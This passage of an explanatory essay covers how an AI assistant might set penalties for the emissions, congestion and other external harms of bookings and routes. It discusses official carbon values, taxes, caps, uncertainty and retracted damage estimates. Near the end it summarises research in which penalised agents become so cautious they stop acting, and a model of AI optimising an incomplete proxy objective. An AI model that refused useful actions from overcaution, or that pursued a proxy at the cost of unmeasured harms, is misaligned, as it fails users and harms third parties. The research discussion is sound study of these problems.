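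Using the official value in each user's country gives identical requests different answers. The American saves $15 and the other two don't, even though all three would add the same emissions to the atmosphere. The provider would also have to decide whether a German living in Chicago counts as German or American.

Pricing by place of emission applies the same carbon price to every traveller on a flight, but similar flights can have different prices. Most of the fuel burns over the Atlantic, where no national value applies, so the table uses the value for the departure airport. On the way home from New York, the price falls to zero and the assistant books the higher-emission flight for everyone.

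The departure rule can even make the assistant choose a flight that emits more and costs more. Suppose a traveller can take flight A from a country with no official carbon value or flight B from London. The assistant adds nothing to A's fare for its 450 kg of emissions and $128 to B's fare for its 350 kg, so it would book A even if B were $100 cheaper.

A single global value avoids these problems, but it also overrides governments that set higher values. If B avoids only 60 kg, its break-even price is $250 a tonne. With a global value of $185 a tonne, the assistant would book A for everyone, although B would be the better choice under the British and German values.

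Averaging official values requires the provider to decide how much each country counts, so it is not a neutral compromise. The simple average of $366, $407 and zero is $258. Weighting the three countries by population lowers it to about $121, which switches the booking to A. Leaving out the United States because it has no official value raises the simple average to $387. The average also mixes different kinds of estimate, since the British figure is the cost of cutting emissions and the German one is an equity-weighted estimate of damage.

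### How companies price their own emissions

Many companies have faced a similar choice internally. The World Bank's *Explore Carbon Pricing Worldwide* says that organisations use internal carbon prices to guide investment, manage climate-related risks and prepare for future regulation. A company may include the price when it estimates a project's cost without collecting any money, or it may charge its departments a fee.

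For those purposes, a company mainly needs to forecast what it will have to pay. Suppose an electric furnace costs $60,000 more than a gas one and avoids 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which works out to $60 a tonne. A company that expects permits to cost $85 a tonne should buy the electric furnace. Where there is no carbon price and no prospect of one, a company that cares only about its own costs should buy the gas furnace.

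A provider that already has an internal carbon price for its data centres shouldn't simply copy it into its assistant, because that price may measure the risk to the provider's profits rather than the harm to other people. A company that wants its internal price to reflect damage has to choose among the same estimates as everyone else.

### Whether to follow the official number

The best reason for an AI provider to track a government's carbon price is that nobody elected the provider. Estimates of the damage from emissions depend on how much future people count and whether losses abroad count at all. These are partly moral questions, and voters can at least remove a government whose answers they dislike.

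Official carbon values can also be consistent and predictable. The Regulatory Policy Committee argues that common values stop government departments from implicitly valuing emissions differently, and let Parliament and businesses examine the trade-offs. If rival assistants used the same official value, a traveller couldn't get a lower carbon price by switching apps. The British government publishes values up to 2050 and plans to review them every five years, because with frequent changes it would be judging policies by different criteria.

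The fact that a carbon price is official doesn't automatically justify an assistant in using it. The UK government says that carbon valuation "is not a policy instrument in itself" and won't affect people or companies unless the government turns it into a real incentive. It values carbon at £273 when judging its own plans but lets emitters buy permits for about £41. An assistant that applied £273 to a family's holiday would go further than the government has chosen to. If it used £41 instead, it would treat a price that depends on the supply of permits as a measure of harm.

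The appraisal value still seems closer to what an assistant needs. Like a penalty term, it is used to rank options without collecting money.

The argument from elections is also weaker across borders. American voters chose the government that withdrew the $190 estimate, but travellers in Paris and farmers in Malawi had no say. If a provider applied the US decision to all its users, one country's voters would control bookings everywhere.

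Slower updates would reduce some of the swings. The UK ETS Authority's *UK ETS carbon price for use in civil penalties 2026* (2025) averages a year of futures prices, and an assistant could do the same to smooth out a brief jump in the price of gas. A one-year average wouldn't do much about the American reversals, which lasted for years. The provider could keep using $190 after the government withdrew it, but then the provider would no longer be following the government's price.

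For carbon dioxide, a provider with users in many countries has a stronger case for using one global price based on damage. It could revise that price on fixed dates, treating official estimates as evidence rather than changing the price whenever a government changes its own. A provider that operates in only one country has more reason to use that country's appraisal value. Market prices are the weakest guide to how large the penalty should be, but the provider still needs them to work out how much of the damage a fare already includes.

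## Avoiding double counting with taxes, tolls and caps

Some fares already include a carbon tax or the cost of emission permits. If an assistant adds the full social cost of carbon to such a fare, it counts part of the damage twice. The penalty should cover only the residual externality, which is the part of marginal damage that no existing charge covers:

penalty per unit = marginal damage − charge already in the user's price

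Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage and both flights' fares already include a tax of $80 a tonne. The tax makes up $36 of flight A's fare and $28 of flight B's. The residual, which is the damage the tax doesn't cover, is $105 a tonne.

| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Fare, including the tax | $400 | $415 |
| Fare plus penalty at $105 a tonne | $447.25 | $451.75 |
| Fare plus penalty at $185 a tonne | $483.25 | $479.75 |

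At $105 a tonne, A's penalty is $10.50 higher than B's, but its fare is $15 lower, so the assistant books A. At the full $185, the gap in penalties is $18.50 and the assistant wrongly books B. A is the right choice because, without the tax, B costs $23 more than A and avoids only $18.50 of damage.

If the existing charge is higher than the damage, the formula gives a negative penalty, and a provider should normally use zero instead. In the earlier bridge example, the correct toll was $10. If the city charges $15, too few people use the bridge, and a penalty of −$5 would bring traffic back to the ideal level. But the assistant would make some users pay $15 to save half an hour that they value at $10. Society would gain overall, mostly through the city's toll revenue, but few users would want an assistant that did this.

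### How much of a charge reaches the user

Pass-through is the share of a tax that shows up in the price. Suppose fares rise by only 40% of the $80 tax because airlines take the rest out of their profits. The fares then include $32 of the $185 a tonne, leaving a residual of $153. The gap in penalties becomes $15.30, slightly more than the $15 difference in fares, so B is the right choice. If an airline instead spread its tax bill evenly over all its tickets, the difference in fares would contain no tax, and the assistant should use the full $185 to choose between the flights.

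Low pass-through doesn't always call for a larger penalty. If a fuel tax cuts demand and oil companies close their most expensive wells, the price at the pump rises by less than the tax. Drivers still pay the whole tax on top of what the last litre costs to produce, so the assistant should subtract all of it from the penalty. A provider therefore needs to know why the price rose by less than the tax, and it can't tell that from the price alone.

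Exemptions are simpler, but an assistant has to know about them. Most countries don't tax fuel for international flights, so a traveller from Paris to Tokyo may pay no fuel tax on the flight, while someone driving to the airport pays it.

Companies that receive free permits often still face the full carbon price. An airline that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it, so at the EU price of $85, each extra tonne still costs the airline $85. The exception is when a government hands out permits in proportion to output. If every passenger earned the airline permits for 300 kg, the cost of flying would fall by $25.50 relative to taking the train. The choice between flights A and B wouldn't change, because a passenger on either would earn the airline the same number of permits.

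Fuel taxes are the hardest case because they pay for roads and discourage several harms at once. A litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, so a tax of 50 cents a litre works out to $217 a tonne, more than the $185 of damage each tonne causes. But driving also causes delay, noise and accidents. An assistant that subtracted the 50 cents from its carbon penalty and again from its congestion penalty would set the total penalty for the trip too low.

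The assistant should add up all the harms and subtract all the charges once. If burning a litre of fuel does 43 cents of climate damage, the driving does another 60 cents of harm, and the driver pays 50 cents in tax, the assistant should count the remaining 53 cents. Whether the government calls the tax a carbon tax or a road tax doesn't matter, because the driver pays it either way. But if the assistant leaves out a harm such as road wear, it should also leave out the part of the tax that covers it. It shouldn't subtract general sales tax, since the user would pay that on most other purchases too.

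### A tonne saved under a cap

Under an emissions cap, companies must hand in a permit for every tonne they emit. When a traveller chooses B over A, the airline needs permits for 100 kg less. The permit price falls very slightly, and another company, perhaps a steelworks, buys the spare permits and emits the 100 kg instead. Economists call this the waterbed effect. With a fixed cap, it offsets the whole saving, as Ritz (2024) explains in *Overlapping climate policies*.

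An extra tonne under such a cap does no extra climate damage, but it forces another company to cut a tonne, which costs about as much as a permit. If the fare includes the permit price, the user has already paid for that cut, so the penalty should be zero.

In many real systems the offset is only partial. If *s* is the share of a saved tonne that stays saved, then:

penalty per tonne = *s* × damage + (1 − *s*) × permit price − charge already in the user's price

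Suppose half of a saving survives. One more tonne then adds half a tonne to total emissions, causing $92.50 of damage, and forces other companies to cut the other half, at a cost of $42.50. The total is $135. The user has already paid $85 of that in the fare, so the penalty is $50. When the fare includes the whole permit price, the formula simplifies to *s* × (damage − permit price).

The same formula applies to power plants. In the earlier charging example, waiting until noon avoided 4.5 kg of emissions from a gas plant, and the break-even price was about $110 a tonne. Suppose the plant is under a fixed cap. If the user's electricity price changes by the hour and includes the permit cost, the penalty is zero. On a flat tariff, the user pays nothing extra for the evening's emissions, so the penalty is the permit price of $85 a tonne. Both penalties are below the break-even price, so the assistant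 should charge the car at 8 p.m., although without a cap it should wait.

A cap has this effect only while it binds. If a government issues more permits than companies will ever need, the permit price falls towards zero and saving a tonne reduces total emissions. Ritz also lists systems with price corridors, including those in the United kingdom and in California and Québec. If the price is at the floor and the regulator withdraws permits to hold it there, the cap behaves like a tax, and savings again reduce the total.

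### The European reserve

The EU system has a different adjustment, the Market Stability Reserve. According to *Tail Dependence in EU Carbon Markets* (2026), the reserve withholds 24% of the surplus when more than 833 million unused permits are in circulation, and releases permits when fewer than 400 million are. Since 2023, the EU has also cancelled permits in the reserve above a threshold. The long-run cap therefore depends on what happens in the market, as Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2023) point out in *Understanding overlapping policies*.

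These rules allow a rough estimate of how much of an emissions saving remains. If the surplus stays well above 833 million and nobody uses the spare permit in the meantime, the reserve absorbs 24% of it in the first year, 24% of the remainder in the second, and so on. The table assumes that the EU cancels everything the reserve absorbs, that a permit costs $85 and that a tonne causes $185 of damage.

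| Years of large surplus | Share of the saving that survives | Penalty per tonne | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 24% | $24 | $2.40 |
| 3 | 56% | $56 | $5.60 |
| 5 | 75% | $75 | $7.50 |

If A and B are flights within Europe that need EU permits, the assistant should book A in every row. Even if the whole saving survived, the gap would be only $10. But the permits cover only carbon dioxide, so a penalty for contrails would still apply in full.

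The offset can also exceed 100%. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021), by the same three economists, finds that some policies lead to additional cuts elsewhere in the system while others raise total emissions, depending on design, location and timing. Timing matters because companies can save permits for later. If a provider announced that it would steer travellers to cleaner flights from 2030, companies might expect permits to be cheaper then and use more now. That would shrink the surplus, so the reserve would cancel fewer permits.

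The surviving share also has to be multiplied by the share of the saving that remains after other travellers respond to the booking. Ritz distinguishes the waterbed effect from displacement within a market, such as when a country closes a coal plant and imports coal power instead, and says such displacement matters for aviation and electricity. If other travellers' responses reduce B's saving from 100 kg to 60 kg and 56% of that survives, total emissions fall by about 34 kg.

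Mondaq's *Reforming The Market Stability Reserve* describes the European Commission's April 2026 proposal to stop cancelling permits. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* reports that the EU has cancelled more than 3 billion permits since 2023, and that negotiators agreed in October to keep cancellation but raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million permits. The European Parliament approved the change in November, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

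A Polish diplomat quoted in UA.News' *EU to raise ETS allowance withdrawal threshold to 700 million* said the main result is that no more permits will be cancelled. If so, permits in the reserve can return to the market later, and the share of an emissions cut that survives falls towards zero. A provider that had set its penalty at $56 a tonne would have to lower it.

One objection to a penalty near zero is that lower demand makes permits cheaper, which could make it easier for politicians to agree on a stricter cap later. The 2026 reform gives this some support, since the Commission proposed it in response to high and volatile energy prices. But nobody can say how much one provider's bookings would influence such a decision, so this is a weak basis for setting the penalty.

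### New York's congestion charge

A toll can be subtracted like a tax. New York's toll is a useful example because researchers have measured its effects and estimated how high it should be. Since January 2025, most cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends. The charge is 75% lower at other times. The transport authority's board had first approved $15.

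*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of New York's toll by using Google Maps data to compare the city with a weighted combination of other large American cities, which allows for changes that would have happened anyway. Speeds in the zone rose by 11% on average, by 15% in the first four months and 10% afterwards. Outside the zone, speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers passed through the zone on their trip. Untolled trips sped up only slightly, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the total benefit to drivers.

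Simpler measures disagree. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that the city's indicator based on yellow taxis fell while the state's before-and-after figures rose. The comparison with other cities is more informative because neither of these measures shows what speeds would have been without the toll.

Other benefits are less consistent. Streetsblog New York City's *Report Shows Yet Another Benefit to Congestion Pricing* (2026) describes a study that found ambulance trips were 63 to 70 seconds faster near the edge of the zone, where the number of cars had fallen by about 21%, but found no consistent effect deeper inside. Cook and colleagues found no detectable change in fine-particle pollution. Spangler's *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (2026) describes a city report that also found almost no statistically significant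 changes in air quality after a year.

These results show that a $9 toll changes behaviour, but not whether it matches the delay a car causes. Two models from before the launch suggest the toll is too low. In an opinion piece, *The Congestion Pricing Toll Really Should Be $80*, Larangeira (2022) used a model by the transport analyst Charles Komanoff. Hierons (2024), in *Spreading the Jam*, built a model in which people can change their route, switch to public transport, move home or change jobs.

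| Estimate | Amount | Amount minus the $9 toll |
|---|---|---|
| Larangeira, delay caused by one more round trip when the toll is $10 | $140 | $131 |
| Larangeira, toll that equals the delay each car then causes | just over $50 | just over $41 |
| Hierons, best single toll for lower Manhattan, in 2024 dollars | $16.38 | $7.38 |

The first two rows differ because a higher toll thins out the traffic. As in the bridge example, the right penalty depends on how many drivers the assistant serves. Under this model, it is about $131 for an assistant with few users and about $41 for a provider that guides most of the city's drivers. (Larangeira's $80 is the toll with the highest net benefit once other effects, such as pollution, are included.)

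Hierons's figure is lower partly because it is the best flat fee for everyone who enters, in a model based on the morning commute, whereas Larangeira counts the delay from a whole round trip. In Hierons's model, a flat fee achieves only 35% of the gains from charging the right toll on every road. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* gives a similar figure of 33% for San Francisco.

Neither estimate is precise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a calculation that put the congestion cost of driving in Washington at peak hours in 2002 at 28 cents per vehicle mile. At that rate, a 20-mile round trip would cause $5.60 of harm, less than New York's toll. But Cato points out that such calculations suit urban motorways better than downtown zones, and that even the 28 cents depends on poorly known inputs. Cook and colleagues found that small cuts in traffic produced large gains in speed,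 which suggests that each car in New York still causes considerable delay.

The amount to subtract also depends on the vehicle and the trip. Ride-hailing passengers pay $1.50 a trip and taxi passengers pay 75 cents. *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* (Ostrovsky and Yang, 2025) criticises the scheme for affecting private drivers much more than people who use taxis, ride-hailing or deliveries. A private car that enters twice in a day pays nothing the second time. An assistant that subtracted $9 for every trip in the zone would undercharge many of them.

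### Computing the residual

An assistant could calculate its penalty for each option in five steps:

1. Identify the jurisdiction from the route, the place where the power plant is, or the road and the hour.
2. Look up the instruments that apply there, such as a tax, a toll or a cap. This table needs regular updates. For example, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes agreement on key safeguards for the new emissions trading system* (2026) says that a separate system for road transport and buildings will start in 2028.
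3. If there is a cap, estimate the share of a saving that survives it, and replace the damage per tonne with *s* × damage + (1 − *s*) × permit price.
4. Work out how much of each charge is in the prices the user is comparing.
5. Add up the harms, subtract the charges once, and use zero if the result is negative.

Suppose a commuter from New Jersey asks whether to drive into Manhattan at 8 a.m. or take the train. Driving is worth $20 more to her than the train, after everything she pays. The round trip burns 1.5 gallons of petrol, which emits about 13 kg of carbon dioxide and does $2.47 of damage at $185 a tonne. She pays the $9 toll and, say, 90 cents in fuel tax. If the cost of delay is Hierons's $16.38, the residual is $8.95, which is less than $20, so the assistant recommends driving. Larangeira's $50 raises the residual to $42.57, and the assistant recommends the train. If she drives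 in and out late at night, when there is hardly any delay, the $2.25 toll and the fuel tax already exceed the climate damage, so the penalty is zero.

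## Setting a penalty when the right magnitude is unknown

Subtracting existing charges from the damage is easy, but nobody knows the damage precisely. GIVE, the model behind the $185 figure, produces a range of $44 to $413 a tonne. A provider can still choose a sensible penalty, because the uncertainty changes fewer decisions than you might expect from such a wide range.

### Sorting choices by break-even price

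Flight B's break-even price of $150 a tonne is within GIVE's range, but many other choices have break-even prices outside it. The table assumes that no existing tax or permit covers the emissions.

| Cleaner option | Extra cost to the user | CO2 avoided | Break-even price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 350 kg flight at $403 instead of A | $3 | 100 kg | $30 | Take it |
| Charging the car at noon, not 8 p.m. | $0.50 | 4.5 kg | $111 | Contested |
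| Flight B instead of A | $15 | 100 kg | $150 | Contested |
| Flight B, landing an hour later | $43.20 | 100 kg | $432 | Reject it |
| Pasta with a smaller footprint | $0.05 | 10 g | $5,000 | Reject it |

An assistant could do this sorting automatically by comparing each break-even price with $44 and $413. It could then focus on the contested choices, for example by looking up a better emissions figure or asking how much the user minds a late arrival.

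The quantities are uncertain too. If the $403 flight avoids only 60 kg, its break-even price rises from $30 to $50 and the choice becomes contested. A choice is therefore settled only if its break-even price stays outside the range for every plausible quantity. The range is also debatable. With the wider range from Moore and colleagues, $32 to $874, the late-landing flight becomes contested as well.

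### Why the mean and not the median

Suppose, for simplicity, that a tonne is equally likely to do $44, $98 or $413 of damage. The median is $98 and the mean is $185. An assistant would book A if it used the median and B if it used the mean.

The mean is correct for a risk-neutral chooser, one that cares only about the average result. Booking B instead of A a million times costs users $15 million and avoids 100,000 tonnes. This leaves the world $10.6 million worse off at $44 a tonne, $5.2 million worse off at $98, and $26.3 million better off at $413. B is the wrong choice in two of the three cases, but it gains $3.5 million on average. The median doesn't reflect how large the highest value is, since it would still be $98 if that value were $4,000.

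Risk neutrality is reasonable here because one provider's bookings are too small to make the world noticeably richer or poorer. Risks to the whole economy belong in the estimate of damage, though they don't always raise it. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes simulations with uncertain economic growth in which greater aversion to risk could raise or lower the social cost of carbon, depending on how willing people were to shift consumption over time.

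The same figures give an upper limit on the value of further research. If the provider learned the true damage before booking, it would switch to A in the two lower-damage cases, saving $10.6 million or $5.2 million per million bookings. Averaged over all three cases, the saving is about $5.27 per booking. For the $403 flight, learning the damage is worth nothing, because none of the three values would change the booking.

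### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme values falls slowly as the values get larger. Suppose a tonne does $100 of damage with probability 1/2, $200 with probability 1/4, $400 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds $50 to the mean, so the mean is infinite, even though the damage is only $100 half the time. If each amount were instead a quarter as likely as the one before, the mean would be $150.

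Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate damage could resemble the first case. In his argument, known as the dismal theorem, people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate produces a fat tail. He also used a standard formula in which the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. For more and more severe disasters, the harm then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of protecting future consumption is infinite.

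An infinite carbon price would be useless to an assistant, which would have to rank flights by emissions alone and ignore the fare. William Nordhaus replied that the price is infinite only if the distribution has a sufficiently fat tail and very low consumption does unlimited harm, and that people don't pay unlimited amounts to reduce tiny risks of catastrophe. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if the value of an extra dollar has any upper limit, the expected value is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can then justify as high a price as a fat-tailed one. Weitzman recognised that some limit was necessary, but the price then depends heavily on where the limit is.

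These replies remove the infinity, but the tail still matters. DICE's damage equation implies that six degrees of warming would cost 12.5% of world output. Cai notes that Weitzman later proposed changing the equation to put that loss at 50%, which raises the social cost of carbon considerably. Cai also reports that including five interacting tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, raised one model's initial estimate nearly eightfold. A provider should therefore check how much of its mean comes from the most extreme cases. If removing the top 1% of outcomes halves the price, the price mostly reflects a judgment about catastrophes.

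### Four rules applied to three flights

Using a mean requires probabilities. Economists call it deep uncertainty when nobody can assign these with confidence, and several rules try to do without them. To compare the rules, we add a flight C that costs $450 and emits 250 kg. The table shows each flight's fare plus damage. Regret is how much more a flight costs, including damage, than the best choice at the same carbon price.

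| | $44 a tonne | $98 a tonne | $413 a tonne | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | $419.80 | $444.10 | $585.85 | $483.25 | $32.60 |
| Flight B | $430.40 | $449.30 | $559.55 | $479.75 | $10.60 |
| Flight C | $461.00 | $474.50 | $553.25 | $496.25 | $41.20 |

- Expected value picks B, which has the lowest average cost.
- The worst-case rule picks C, because its highest cost, $553.25, is lower than the other flights' highest costs.
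- Minimising the largest regret picks B, which is never more than $10.60 worse than the best flight.
- The interval rule picks a flight only if it is best across the whole range. None is, since A is best below $150 a tonne, B between $150 and $350, and C above $350. The assistant therefore asks the user.

Cai calls the worst-case rule "often too conservative". For a carbon penalty, it means charging the highest price on the list, since every flight looks worst at that price. Adding an estimate of $1,200 a tonne would raise the effective price to $1,200, however unlikely the estimate was.

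Minimising regret is less extreme, but it also ignores probabilities. Suppose new evidence cuts the chance of the $413 case to 10% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The mean falls to about $105, so A now has the best expected value, but the worst-case rule still leads to C and the regret rule to B.

The regret rule has a stranger defect, which is that a search result the assistant never recommends can change which flight the user gets. Suppose the search also finds a train that costs $515 and emits almost nothing. At $413 a tonne the train is the best option, so B's largest regret rises to $44.55 while C's stays at $41.20. Under the rule, the assistant now picks C over B, although it rejects the train, whose largest regret is $95.20.

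Deferring to the user avoids false precision, but the user pays the fare and bears almost none of the damage. If most users choose the cheapest flight, the interval rule has much the same effect as a carbon price of zero in every contested case. The assistant also has to ask the user too many questions, since a wide range makes many choices contested.

For routine bookings, expected value is the best default. Its probabilities are open to dispute, but the other rules also rely on disputable judgments, because someone has to decide which values are plausible enough to include. A regret calculation is a useful check when the probabilities are little more than guesses, and asking the user makes sense when the choice is contested and the amounts are large.

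### The cost of a wrong price

Small errors in a price do little harm. In the earlier example of a provider with a daily emissions cap, each extra dollar on the carbon price cut emissions by 5 tonnes a day. Suppose the true damage is $185 a tonne and the provider charges $100. Its assistants miss all the cuts that cost between $100 and $185 a tonne, which total 85 × 5 = 425 tonnes a day. The first tonne missed would have brought a net gain of $85 and the last almost nothing, so the average is $42.50 a tonne and the total loss is about $18,100 a day.

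In general, when the response is linear:

loss = ½ × (tonnes cut per dollar) × (price − true damage)²

Because the error is squared, doubling it quadruples the loss.

| Price charged | Loss per day if the damage is $185 |
|---|---|
| $0 | $85,600 |
| $51 | $44,900 |
| $100 | $18,100 |
| $185 | $0 |
| $283 | $24,000 |
| $370 | $85,600 |
| $413 | $130,000 |

A price of $51 is much too low but still achieves nearly half of the possible gain. A price of $370, twice the true value, is exactly as bad as no price. So a positive penalty is better than none if it is less than twice the true value. The tolls in the bridge example followed the same pattern.

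If the damage is $44 a tonne, a penalty of $185 fails this test and does $44,900 more harm a day than no penalty. If the damage is $98, the same penalty passes narrowly. A cautious provider could charge just under $88, which does better than no penalty across GIVE's whole range. With the three equally likely values, that price still gives nearly three-quarters of the expected gain from charging $185.

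The condition applies to the residual externality, so an existing tax makes it stricter. If the damage is $98 a tonne and the fare includes $80 of tax, the residual is $18 and the penalty has to stay below $36.

It also relies on the linear response, which spreads users' break-even prices evenly. Suppose instead that every user faces the choice between A and B, and the true damage is $140 a tonne. A penalty of $185 is far less than twice the damage, but it makes everyone pay $15 to avoid $14 of harm. A provider can check for this by plotting the break-even prices of its bookings. If many cluster between the plausible prices, a rough number is riskier than the formula implies.

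### How researchers tune side-effect penalties

Researchers in reinforcement learning also penalize unwanted side effects, usually without an estimate of the damage. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give an agent several auxiliary goals. The penalty for an action is based on how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. Smashing a vase, for example, rules out any goal that needs the vase. A coefficient sets how much reward the agent gives up to avoid such changes.

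Turner and his colleagues divide the penalty by a reference amount, such as the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, so that the coefficient's meaning depends less on the size of the rewards. A designer can choose the coefficient by starting with a high value, at which the agent does almost nothing, and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

In a follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a set of games in which an agent builds or removes patterns of cells and can accidentally disturb others. They raised the coefficient gradually during training and compared several final values. A moderately higher value made the agent more cautious, and even higher values made it stop moving.

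An assistant could fail in the same way. If a trip is worth $600 to the user, flight A stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about $444 a tonne, and flight B at about $529. Above about $529, the assistant would recommend staying at home.

Tuning works in these games because the researcher can see which patterns the agent has disturbed, but nobody can tell from a flight booking whether it did too much damage. A tester who lowered a carbon coefficient until the bookings looked sensible would be choosing a price by intuition. If the tester thought B was the sensible booking, the coefficient would end up above $150 a tonne. Tuning is better suited to finding the coefficient above which the assistant stops being useful.

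### Disagreements that evidence can't settle

Part of the range in carbon prices comes from disagreement about values. Cai notes that the economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for multiplying well-being by 0.999 for each year of delay, while the DICE model used 0.985. Before adjusting for economic growth, harm a century from now counts for 90% of its size under Stern's factor and 22% under DICE's. More climate data wouldn't resolve this disagreement. Experts in a survey that Cai cites recommended discount rates with a median of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points.

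This disagreement is enough to change the booking. Under GIVE's mean estimate, flight B is the better choice at discount rates of 1.5% and 2%, and flight A is better at 2.5% and 3%.

The discount rate also depends on forecast consumption growth, and uncertainty about a forecast needs different treatment. Suppose growth makes the right rate equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A loss of $1,000 in a century is then worth either $370 or $52 today, an average of $211. Discounting at the average rate of 2% would give only $138. The provider should average the present values rather than the rates, because one of the two forecasts will turn out to be closer to the truth.

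If the rates differ because two people disagree about how much future generations count, the same $211 average is a compromise between them. It depends on how much weight each person gets, and no later discovery will show that the weights were right. A provider should therefore average over the uncertain facts separately for each set of values and publish the results side by side, as with GIVE's means at those four discount rates. If it merged them into one range, readers could mistake a difference in values for uncertainty about the facts.

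The distinction also affects what an assistant should ask. A user can say how much future harm should matter, but asking them how much damage a tonne of emissions does would only replace an expert estimate with a guess.

### When a published estimate fails

Estimates can also fail outright. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. The paper used regional economic data to project that climate change would reduce incomes by 19% within 26 years and cost $38 trillion a year by 2049.

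The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the paper's damage function in scenarios it published that November. The resulting losses were three times larger than in earlier NGFS scenarios, according to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*.

*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang removed one country at a time from the data and found that Uzbekistan, whose figures contained anomalies, accounted for much of the result. Without it, the projected loss fell from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050, according to figures from Hsiang in *Turns Out Major Climate Study Peddled by Media Relied on Bunk Data*, an article on the conservative news site The Daily Signal.

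The second critique, by Christof Schötz, concerned the margin of error. Neighbouring regions often boom and slump together, so data from a hundred regions may provide little more information than data from a few. *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (2025) concludes that the original paper's results are statistically insignificant after correcting for this correlation.

After Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and changed their method, their estimated loss fell from 19% to 17%, with a wider range. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, acknowledging that the changes were "too substantial for a correction" (Retraction Watch, 2025). PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between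 distant but economically linked regions.

A carbon price may need to change substantially even when the central estimate barely changes. Suppose a provider combines two independent estimates, $100 and $400 a tonne, each with a standard error of $50. Weighting each by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard error) gives $250. If the standard error of the higher estimate is really $150, its weight falls to a ninth of the other's. The combined price then drops to $130 and the assistant books A instead of B, even though neither estimate has changed.

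The central banks' response is a good model for a provider. NGFS (2025) posted a disclaimer when the critiques appeared. On the day of the retraction, it told users which outputs depended on the paper and promised a new method for the scenarios due at the end of 2026. It could identify those outputs because it knew where its calculations used the damage function. A provider that keeps a similar record for its penalty can remove a failed study and recalculate the same day. A provider that took its $185 from GIVE would have had nothing to remove, since GIVE dates from 2022 and adds up damage sector by sector.

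A retraction also doesn't show that the damage is small. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argues that the threat remains even though the true figure is disputed. Later evidence is mixed. Pielke, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, describes a preprint by Finbar Curtin and Matt Burgess that found similar weaknesses in three other influential studies, including the one by Bilal and Känzig that puts the cost above $1,200 a tonne. But a scientific review from October 2026, covered in Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, concludes that earlier work substantially underestimated the social cost of carbon.

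A provider should correct known errors at once, but new findings like these can wait for its next scheduled revision, when it can weigh them against everything else published since the last one.

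## Harm that moves to effects without a price

Even an accurate carbon price can do damage if the penalty term leaves out other harms, because the assistant may then choose options that reduce the harms it counts while increasing the others. Under an emissions cap, a tonne saved by one company can be emitted by another, whereas an incomplete penalty term can replace one kind of harm with a different kind.

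### A detour past a school

Suppose a driver can reach the office by a busy main road or by residential streets that run past a school. The assistant prices other drivers' delay at $20 an hour and carbon dioxide at $185 a tonne but ignores noise and danger to children. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Cost of the trip | Main road | Residential streets |
|---|---|---|
| User's time and fuel | $6.00 | $6.50 |
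| Delay to other drivers | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| Carbon dioxide | $0.37 | $0.33 |
| Total that the assistant counts | $9.37 | $7.33 |
| Noise | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| Danger to children | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Full total | $9.67 | $10.73 |

With no penalty, the assistant picks the main road, which is 50 cents cheaper for the user. With the penalty, it picks the residential streets, which improves its objective by $2.04. But the harm to other people rises from $3.67 to $4.23 and the user loses 50 cents, so each diverted trip leaves people $1.06 worse off than without the penalty.

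Adding a national average cost for noise and accidents might not fix this, because both routes would get about the same charge per kilometre. Teusch and Braathen (2019), in *Are environmental tax policies beneficial?*, note that such costs tend to be much higher on urban roads than on rural ones, and advise against using averages. Their advice also applies to two streets in one town.

### How bad an incomplete objective can get

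*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this problem. A human cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot acts for the human, but its objective, the proxy, includes only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

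The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only ad revenue and engagement quality.

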